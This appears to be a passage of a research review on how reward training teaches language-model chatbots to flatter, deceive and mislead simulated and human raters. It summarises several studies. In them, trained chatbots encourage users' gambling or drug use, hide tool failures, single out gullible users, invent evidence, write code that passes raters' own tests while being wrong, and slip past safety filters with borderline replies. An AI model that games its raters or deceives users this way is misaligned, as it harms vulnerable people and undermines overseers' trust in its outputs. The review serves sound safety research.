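The simulated users in the recommender experiments followed a few equations. A language model can simulate more varied users, who describe a problem in ordinary words, respond to a chatbot and rate its replies. Researchers can then train the chatbot with thousands of these users, including vulnerable ones. Running the same experiment on real vulnerable people would be unethical.

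### Training on a simulated thumbs-up

Williams and Carroll started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the cycle with fresh conversations. They did this in four settings:

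| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user is tempted by something harmful, such as gambling or theft, and wants encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails every time, and only the chatbot can see this | To hide the failure, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
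| Politics | A user's question gives away their political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had to find it by chance among its own replies. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to do it unnoticed. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users similarly showed more misaligned behaviour as their performance improved.

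The advice setting most closely resembles an AI preparing a panel for a later verdict. If the simulated user takes the harmful action, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and the user may then rate the rest of the conversation more generously. Training counted every reply in a top-rated conversation as a good example, so the chatbot's first reply got credit for that later generosity. The chatbot learned to exploit this, but only because the researchers had built the link into the simulation, which they call unrealistic.

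### Targeting two users in a hundred

In those runs every user was gameable. For the therapy setting, Williams and Carroll then made most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement of their harmful habits. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which implied that the gameable ones were gullible or too dependent on their therapist. It still learned to encourage gameable users' harmful habits when they were only 2% of users, while advising the others properly. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, it scored the same as before training.

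Notes like these come close to announcing who will reward bad advice. The researchers therefore ran four further checks without the "gullible" label, with half of the users gameable:

- In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the label, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful and so less likely to try anything harmful.
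- In another, there were no notes, but the user's message made it fairly clear which kind of user had written it. Learning was again faster.
- When the messages gave only faint hints, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart within one reply but had no trouble with two.
- When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, the chatbot could learn who was who only from their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the rest.

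The last two checks are the most relevant to the panel, because they suggest that a model can find out during a conversation what a person will reward. Several sessions would give it many more chances to do so than two replies. But these checks do not show that a model can find a rare gameable user without help. If only 2% of users were gameable and the rewards were equal and opposite, as in the earlier illustration, a model that made errors this often would lose far more reward than it gained. Williams and Carroll expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users.

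### Safety data and filters

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, it hardly fell even when three quarters of the data came from public safety datasets. The chatbot did score better on the standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect.

The researchers also had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly best, and it failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot learned from borderline replies that got through and then produced openly harmful ones. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to raise doubts about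 the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, even though its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

The second problem would be worse for a filter on the panel's transcripts. When a chatbot discourages a booking, there is at least a visible error that it failed to report, but a slanted description of how pigs live may contain no false statement and no omission that a filter could identify.

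### Why the ten-step runs say little

In all four settings, the chatbot replied only once or twice per conversation. Williams and Carroll also trained over as many as 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with the short conversations. This seems to count against the idea that long episodes make steering more likely.

However, training at that length was unstable, and the researchers concluded that their method did not optimize well enough for it. The chatbot may therefore have had an incentive that it did not learn to pursue. The settings also gave it little to gain from patience, because someone who already gives top marks to a single encouraging reply can hardly give a higher rating to a chatbot that spends nine replies preparing them.

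A better test would need users who resist at first and grow more generous later, as Bob did, and evidence that the same algorithm can learn a harmless ten-step skill. Training over several steps did work in the programming experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, where the model learned to write useless tests only when the reward for later passing those tests counted towards the step of writing them. But that experiment had only two steps, and its evaluator was a set of tests.

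Williams and Carroll also asked one trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying to a restaurant owner who was three days off methamphetamine and afraid of losing his job. In its notes, the chatbot recommended a small dose, partly to "keep him coming back to therapy". Training had never rewarded return visits, so the model may have picked up this idea from ordinary text about businesses and their clients. The model was also instructed very forcefully to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produces its reply.

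### Raters the model knows nothing about

Developers usually collect ratings from paid annotators, and Williams and Carroll argue that these people are harder to exploit than users. The model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can't exploit that person's weaknesses and has to rely on whatever works on average. They note an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as the panel does, because the model can learn about them from the conversation.

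Their argument does not settle what a model does when it has to please an unknown mixture of people. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with the training environment from *RLVER* (2025), in which a language model plays a troubled user and the chatbot earns reward according to how the user feels. Each simulated user has a private goal, and in the original environment 24.6% want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

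Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot about the same size as Llama-3-8B, and varied the share of these validation-seekers from 0 to 50%. The reward was the user's emotional score at the end of the conversation, so it came from someone the conversation had already affected. The chatbot could not see the user's goal.

They tested the trained chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Two language models labelled whether each reply *endorsed* the poster. A reply did so if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. A warm reply that also named a fault did not normally count.

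Before training, the chatbot endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. This rate rose by 3.1 percentage points according to one judge, and 4.4 according to the other, for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. Asking for honesty made almost no difference. Across the runs with 25% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 12.7 points for at-fault posters who made no request and by 11.1 points for those who asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong.

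### A lower bar with the same eyesight

A chatbot might endorse more people who are at fault because it has become worse at recognizing fault, or because it recognizes fault as well as before but endorses them anyway.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study such judgments, measures the two separately. Let $H$ be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the chatbot endorses and $F$ the share of at-fault posters. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

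$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

*Discrimination*, $d'$, measures how differently the chatbot treats the two groups and is zero when it treats them alike. The *criterion*, $c$, is the threshold for endorsement, and a lower value means the chatbot endorses everyone more readily.

The untrained chatbot endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a discrimination ($d'$) of about 0.69 and a criterion ($c$) of about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46, making the chatbot more willing to endorse both groups, and raised discrimination slightly, by 0.12. Applied to the untrained chatbot's figures, those changes would bring endorsement to about 79% of not-at-fault posters and 50% of at-fault ones.

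A drop like this would be hard to spot on a panel. The AI would still give better arguments more praise, and it would pass a test of whether it can tell a good objection from a bad one. Sycophancy and empathy tests did not reveal the shift in these chatbots either.

If validation-seekers and other users had given equal and opposite rewards, more than half of users would have had to seek validation for the chatbot to learn to endorse everyone. For endorsing everyone to raise the average reward when only a quarter did, each of the others must on average have taken away less than about a third of what each validation-seeker gave. Zhang and colleagues add that the chatbot rarely challenged users to begin with, so training had few candid replies to reinforce. In the therapy experiment, by contrast, the non-gameable users rated sound advice highly. This difference probably matters as much as the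 difference in what the chatbots knew. A few panellists who enjoy agreement could therefore lower an AI's standards if the rest merely tolerate it.

### When the chatbot knows the goal

In further runs, 24.6% of users were validation-seekers, and the chatbot learned each user's goal during training, either from its instructions or from the user's first message. It then mostly targeted its endorsements at validation-seekers, endorsing at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained chatbot had, by 5 to 31 points depending on the run, according to the first judge. There was a small spillover to posters who asked for honesty, whose endorsement rate rose by about 3 points.

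If a quarter of at-fault posters wanted validation, these figures would put the overall endorsement rate between 26% and 46%, a range that includes the original 34%. The average could easily hide the change, as it did when 2% of therapy users were gameable.

Withholding the rater's wishes from a model protects against targeting, as Williams and Carroll argue for paid annotators, but not against steering in general, because the same reward then leads the model to please everybody a little more. People who want candour are worse off with this model than with one that can identify them. In both cases, the model's endorsement tracked fault no more closely than before training.

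The two papers report different results on how meaningful the information about users has to be. Favourite colours were enough for the therapy chatbot to target users, but when Zhang and colleagues attached an arbitrary tag to each type of user, their model did not learn to target them. They made only one such run, and it settled into a different way of earning reward, so it is weak evidence against the colour result. The colour experiment also gave the chatbot many more examples to learn from, because half of its users were gameable.

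Panellists discussing pigs over several sessions would show what they want far more meaningfully than a colour or a tag could. The stated-goal runs are therefore the better guide to private sessions with the AI, and the hidden-goal runs to raters who judge isolated replies and never speak to the model.

### A third party who reads the conversation

A natural way to keep a user's taste for validation out of the reward is to use scores from a judge that took no part in the conversation. In another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the user's emotional score with a rating by a separate language model. They gave this judge the whole conversation but not the user's profile or emotional score, and they did not mention agreement in its instructions.

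Most of the effect remained when the judge's ratings set the reward. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none was 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 when the users' own feelings set the reward. The effect probably persisted because the judge could see how users reacted and gave higher ratings to conversations they liked. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotional scores.

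This weakens the case for having a separate panel read the transcripts. If those readers see the first panel's thanks and growing agreement, they may reward the AI for pleasing the first panel. Removing the panellists' replies might help, but it would also remove the objections the AI was answering.

### Strong optimization with nothing to exploit

The runs without validation-seekers are the best evidence here on whether stronger optimization alone makes a chatbot more agreeable. In all of these runs, the Qwen chatbot's endorsement rate stayed within 3 points of its starting value at every measurement. The rate might have risen whatever the reward, because reinforcement learning wears away a chatbot's earlier training as its behaviour moves further from where it started.

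When some users sought validation, further training raised endorsement of at-fault posters, and the rise came sooner when more users sought it. With half of the users seeking validation, endorsement rose from 34% to between 40% and 42% by step 30 of 100. With a quarter, the rise appeared only at step 60 or 100. This fits the tilted-policy formula, in which strength multiplies the reward advantage of flattery and has no effect if that advantage is zero.

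The range of strengths was modest because training lasted only 100 steps and penalized moving away from the starting model. The result was also less clear for a second chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 6 points in one run without validation-seekers, compared with 18 to 22 points with 50% validation-seekers.

Chatbots that other groups had trained for empathy and released publicly show a similar pattern. Five of the six that Zhang and colleagues could use were more likely than their starting models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. For one chatbot, the endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. But the researchers had predicted the effect for two particular chatbots and found it clearly in only one. Each of the six also differs from its starting model in much more than the users it was trained with.

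### Judges that never change

A fixed judge can favour agreement even if nobody intended it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used paired rubrics in training, written by a language model whose instructions did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Chatbots trained on rubrics of this kind agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, only 2 percentage points more than those trained under a neutral judge. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to have an effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it. The danger therefore comes from particular rubrics, and a developer can look for it by reading them.

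Quirks in a reward model are harder to identify. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot against a frozen reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". In a second task, a story-writing model eventually put the word "galactic" in almost every story.

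They also trained the chatbot over several turns of conversation with a simulated user, and retrained the reward model on the tricks they had found, but neither prevented the hacking. It helped to have a language model inspect samples during training and add penalties for new tricks, and the chatbot then finished at 3.80. This works only if someone or something can recognize the tricks, and a repeated "Okay" is easier to recognize than a subtly unfair argument.

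### Training over whole conversations

Tests of single replies may miss much sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) evaluated chatbots over whole conversations, without training them, and used an automated judge to quote the sentence that showed each failure most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences came from the first reply, and 57 to 63% came from the last two. The tables divide conversations into five positions, and an even spread would have put 20% in the first and 40% in the last two, so failures did build up, but less than the raw figures suggest.

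Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried to train this kind of behaviour away. In their main task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and view a house. They measured deception by its effect on the buyer:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi-b_n\rVert_1-\lVert \phi-b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true features of the house, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs about them before and after the seller's $n$ statements. The result is positive if the seller leaves the buyer further from the truth. Of the five measures they compared, this one agreed best with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was.

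| Seller | Success at the task | Deception (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained on success alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained to keep deception low | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The seller in the last row deceived 77.6% less than the instruction-tuned version. Its success also appears lower, but results varied so much between conversations that the researchers do not count the drop as significant. The third row is no more informative than the ten-step runs about whether training for success over a whole conversation encourages deception, because that seller became less successful, which means the training failed at its aim.

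The method depends on knowing $\phi$. Whether a house has a garage is a matter of fact, but there is no agreed list of moral facts about pigs to compare with the panel's final beliefs. The method could still cover the factual part of the discussion, such as how pigs respond to pain.

Another approach changes when people give their ratings. *RLHS* (2025) showed evaluators the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they rated it. In three advice tasks, the resulting chatbots served users better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied. This supports the argument from the clickbait example that a later verdict can be a better one. In both cases, though, the later verdict improves because evaluators have new evidence about whether the advice was good, which a panel that has only talked for longer may not have.

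### A supervisor who remembers

Researchers have paid less attention to evaluators who return. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to simulating them in *LH-Deception*. One language model worked through 14 connected tasks for a start-up, such as estimating its market and planning its launch. Another played a supervisor, who reviewed up to three attempts at each task, remembered earlier work and kept running scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. At random points the simulation added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw unless they got a report within two weeks. Afterwards, a third model read the whole history and marked deceptive steps.

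The 11 models tested deceived in 21% to 79% of interactions. In the two models tested at different levels of pressure, deception rose as pressure went from low to high, although in one of them, GPT-4o, it fell again at the most extreme level. Reading the full history revealed 7.1% more deception than judging only the step after each event. Some models began with small departures from the truth and moved to inventing facts over several steps.

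The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less. If real panellists reacted this way, having them return would discourage deception that they could eventually notice, which is the third effect of a longer horizon that Carroll and colleagues describe. But the comparison is between different models, and a model that does poor work may both lose trust because of that work and deceive more often to cover it up.

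More importantly, the models saw the supervisor's feedback in the conversation but were not trained on the supervisor's scores. The simulation therefore measures habits the models already had before they began working with a returning supervisor. It cannot show whether training with a returning supervisor makes steering more likely. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with returning supervisors and another with a new supervisor for every task, keeping everything else the same.

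### What simulated users can stand in for

Simulated users are most useful for comparisons like this. Zhang and colleagues could change the share of validation-seekers while holding the chatbot, the algorithm and the number of steps fixed, which nobody could do with a real population. Their result and the therapy experiments show that ordinary training methods can produce both a threshold shift and targeting when the reward favours them.

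These experiments don't establish how often real people reward such behaviour. The researchers wrote the users' characters, and a language model generated those characters' ratings of each reply. Small choices in the design of a simulated user can affect the results. In *RLVER*, chatbots trained with a more demanding simulated user did worse than those trained with the standard one. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users also tend to be more sycophantic than real ones and respond differently to a sycophantic model. Williams and Carroll reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to be gameable. This is a fair defence of the claim that targeting can happen, provided that the model can learn to identify those users from clues they leave.

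A more serious gap for the panel is that the simulated users in these training runs had no standards that a chatbot could lastingly change, as a panel's might, except in the advice setting, where the researchers wrote the users' later pleasure into the simulation. The therapy users wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything, and the validation-seekers arrived with fixed goals, so the chatbots learned to exploit weaknesses that were already there. Williams and Carroll call this feedback "gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

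## Studies with human raters

Experiments with simulated users and automated judges can show that a model learns to exploit a score, but testing whether the same tricks work on people requires human raters. Few researchers have trained a language model and then measured how well human raters judge its work. The most direct attempt found that training the model made raters worse at spotting its errors, though another group has since disputed the cause.

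### More approval without more accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and about 34 tests determined whether it was correct.

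No humans scored outputs during training. For the reading task, the researchers used two frozen reward models in separate runs. The task-specific model predicted people's judgments of arguments on this kind of question, and the general one predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot had shown that people check a program by writing two or three easy tests. This rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 between one person's judgments and another's.

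The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the arguments in the reading task, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. Raters had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program. They could search the passage or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

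| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs that raters approved | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after training | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

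Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Their errors therefore did not increase because they had become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people do not explain the result either. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it is based on ten people.

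Raters' comments suggest how the trained models misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were easier to believe. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its error. The trained version did this less. The trained coding model's programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its layout made the error easy to find.

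These results suggest that freezing the reward may not protect people from being misled. The trained models had no contact with the raters they later misled, and changing a rater's mind could not have increased their reward. Misleading a person is still harder than exploiting a reward model, because a person can notice things that the reward model was never fitted to detect. For example, a psychologist would soon tire of the counselling chatbot that began most of its replies with "Okay". When people do accept wrong answers more often, the model has found a weakness that they share with the reward model. A model trained on frozen predictions of the panel's verdicts could likewise be skilled at misleading the panel before the first session.

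Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on true correctness, and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Accuracy improved, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed reward. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What the model and its judge could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but ended up questioning it, in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?* They reran the reading task with the general reward model, and again reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Even the original study's starting model answered B 88.5% of the time.

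Chandna and colleagues found two likely causes in the code. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. Second, the model in training did receive the passage, but the code cut it to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. In 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples, they did not, so the model usually had to guess.

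Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

- Both the model and the reward model received the whole passage.
- They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts.
- They asked the model to reason before answering, and gave the reward model instructions that distinguished verified quotations from unverified ones.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%. Reward rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

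In a further run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but hid the passage from the reward model and shortened the other copy again. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, though the original fall was only about two points. They count the lack of a fall as an absence of reward hacking. That definition is narrow, because a model whose reward rises while its answers stay at chance may still be learning to persuade. Settling this would require human raters, which the re-examination did not use.

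It also covered only one of the three set-ups. Each run needed eight large processors for about three days, and the researchers lacked the resources to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new instructions. They checked the programming task less thoroughly. The study's code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense, unreadable code. But the researchers would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result, so that result is still fairly credible. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they dispute the claim that this study shows it happening under standard training.

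### The dispute over realism

Chandna and colleagues published a reply from the original team alongside their criticisms. The team defends the flaws in the reward models as a deliberate part of the design. It argues that nobody instructed the models to deceive or rewarded deception as such, and that many ordinary training set-ups have rewards a model can exploit. It says it withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, and that earlier experiments on AI debate also kept the full text from judges. It defends the shortened passages on the grounds that popular training software often cuts inputs and many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

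Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that confirmed quotations. They also complain that the paper never mentions these design choices. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Few readers could have worked out the design from this table.

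The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the model in training. Raters are often hurried, even if the raters in this study could at least search the passage. But a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer the question, and anyone who wanted correct answers would try to avoid doing so.

Despite these limitations, people did accept many more wrong answers after the model was trained. The study is therefore evidence that persuasion learned from a frozen reward can work on people, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces such persuasion.

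### Checking, and an honest way to earn reward

A simple formula shows why the missing passages may have mattered so much. Suppose a model's average reward for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] = c\cdot P(\text{correct}) + s$$

where $c$ is the extra reward for being correct and $s$ is the reward for sounding persuasive. If the judge cannot check the answer, $c$ is about zero and only persuasion pays. If the judge can check but the model cannot find the right answer, $P(\text{correct})$ stays where it is and again only persuasion can raise the reward. In the original reading runs, $c$ was near zero and $P(\text{correct})$ was stuck near one half for most questions. The corrected run fixed both problems at once, so it does not show which of them mattered more.

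The corrected run had a very different outcome, even though it still used a frozen reward model, single-answer episodes and no information about individual raters. Whether raters can check the work and whether the model has an honest way to improve its score may therefore matter as much as any of the six conditions.

The panel discussing pigs could check facts and arguments much better than a rater with three minutes. But the moral judgment itself has no known answer to check against, so $c$ is likely to be smallest for that judgment. The AI could also run out of honest ways to do better. Once it has given its best arguments and answered the main objections, it may gain little from further sessions except by sounding better.

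### People who came back after two years

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' replies for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned for *PRISM-X* and talked with four chatbots side by side, without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama chatbot;
- a copy that the researchers had tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings together;
- a copy tuned on the same ratings with a learned code for each person, so that it could adapt to the individual;
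- a Llama chatbot whose instructions included a written description of the person.

Participants spent at least two minutes on each set of conversations and then rated each chatbot from 0 to 100. They rated the individually tuned chatbot 5.8 points above the ordinary one and the pooled one 4.3 points above it, so individual tuning gained about 1.5 points more than pooled tuning. The chatbot with the written description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one, largely because it wrote shorter replies.

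An automated grader scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10. The two tuned chatbots scored 0.50 points higher than the others on sycophancy and 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking, which means acting as a friend instead of a tool. They also scored 0.46 points higher on specificity, giving more concrete advice and fewer platitudes.

All three traits were associated with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for reply length. Each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.9 more rating points, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait gives about 2.2 rating points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that the tuned chatbots gained slightly more from being concrete than from being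 agreeable and friendly combined. People rewarded both the good and the bad changes, and an average rating does not separate the two.

Sycophancy increased even though the tuning used a fixed set of people's old comparisons, with no live ratings. Unlike the reading study, this one had no missing passages that could explain the result.

### What a returning rater and a known identity added

*PRISM-X* shows that people's preferences about AI behavior can last. When participants returned in 2025, the researchers showed them their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still fitted. A model tuned on someone's old ratings can therefore please that person much later. But the study is no evidence that a model would try to win over a rater because the rater is coming back. Participants returned only once, they had rated different models in 2023, and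 training did not reward replies for what their raters did two years later.

The study varied how much the model knew about the rater. Individual tuning added only 1.5 points, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people like much the same things and that knowing who they are helps little. However, an average can hide targeting, as it did with the simulated therapy users. The sycophancy comparison also groups the two tuned chatbots together, so it does not show whether the individually tuned one flattered mainly the people who rewarded it.

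PRISM also had only about 46 ratings per person, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM received ratings across the entire scale. A chatbot cannot learn much about someone from so few noisy ratings, so the gain might be larger after several sessions of discussion.

### A month of daily conversations

The best human evidence on repeated contact comes from an experiment that did no training on ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some chatbots warmer and others colder by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. (The "steering" in their title refers to this technique for controlling a model, and not to influence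 on raters.)

After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of warmth and came to like the cold chatbots more. The difference in attachment, however, grew over the month. Users of the warm chatbots were sadder than users of the cold ones when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average.

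The extra points that raters gave for warmth mostly wore off over repeated meetings, so training on ratings from first meetings would reward warmth more than training on ratings from returning raters. This complicates the worry about returning evaluators, because the theorem about long horizons assumed that an influenced rater stays influenced. People found the warm chatbots less engaging over time even as they grew more attached to them.

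But each chatbot kept the same level of warmth all month, whatever ratings it got, whereas a model in training could adjust. Moderately warm chatbots were more popular than very warm ones, so training might lead to a level of warmth that people do not tire of, or to a model that becomes warmer only before the last session. The experiment cannot show whether either would happen.

Warmth had no effect on how helpful people found the chatbot, at the start or later. People could apparently separate charm from usefulness when asked about each. In *PRISM-X*, participants gave only a single overall preference, and sycophancy was associated with higher scores. Developers might therefore reduce steering by asking the panel specific questions about the reasoning instead of asking how good the AI was overall. Giving the chatbot a memory of previous conversations made no difference to the ratings. That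 fits the small gain from individual tuning, though nobody had trained the chatbot to use its memory to please people.

### How simulated users differ from people

*PRISM-X* repeated its whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants did, but they were much worse at predicting individuals' preferences. After holding their own conversations, they chose the same favourite as the real person 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The real participants' ratings and rankings, taken minutes apart, agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

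Simulated users were also biased by the order in which they saw the chatbots. They ranked the chatbot that came first in their input as best 45% of the time and the one that came last only 7% of the time. Real people ranked the chatbot in each screen position as best between 23% and 29% of the time. A model trained on simulated users' judgments could earn reward from biases that human raters don't share.

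For long episodes, the most important difference between real and simulated users is how flattery develops over the conversation. When a real person became more sycophantic towards the chatbot, the chatbot tended to become slightly more sycophantic in its next reply, and vice versa. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot tended to become slightly less so. Experiments with simulated users may therefore understate how much flattery builds up over a long deliberation with people.

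Other comparisons have also found that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators overly cooperative and more uniformly positive in their feedback. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents and found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

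*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what a model learns from simulated users carries over to people. The researchers trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user, and automated judges supplied the reward. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user, and another was trained on real users' messages. Reward rose during training for both assistants, but in a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is effectively a tie. The assistant trained with the other simulator won 58%.

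Nobody has tested whether the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage gambling would succeed with real gamblers. The role-playing result is a reason to doubt it, since language models also played the chatbot's users. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason to expect some carry-over, because tricks learned from very crude rewards worked on their human raters. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues based their rewards on human judgments or on how people check programs, just as Suh and colleagues' better simulator learned from human messages. If so, more realistic simulators would help developers build better assistants but would also make any steering learned in simulation more effective on people.

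### Comparisons that nobody has made with people

These studies varied only one of the six conditions, the model's knowledge of the rater during training, and *PRISM-X* did so to measure preference, not steering. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training, which gives only two levels of optimization strength. Kirk and colleagues varied how often people interacted with a chatbot, but the chatbot did not learn from them.

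No human study appears to have compared training that scores a whole deliberation with training that scores each reply. There also appear to be no human studies comparing returning raters with new ones during training, live ratings with a frozen reward model fitted to the same people's ratings, or models that have information about how raters will score them with models that don't.

Short conversations would take a large but not impossible amount of human time. Kirk and colleagues collected about 37,500 ratings from returning participants, and the corrected reading run used about 30,000 episodes, so one live training run of that size would need a study about as large as theirs. Comparing two conditions would take at least two such runs. Using a panel would take far more time, because getting five people for each of 30,000 verdicts would mean filling 150,000 places, each for several sessions.

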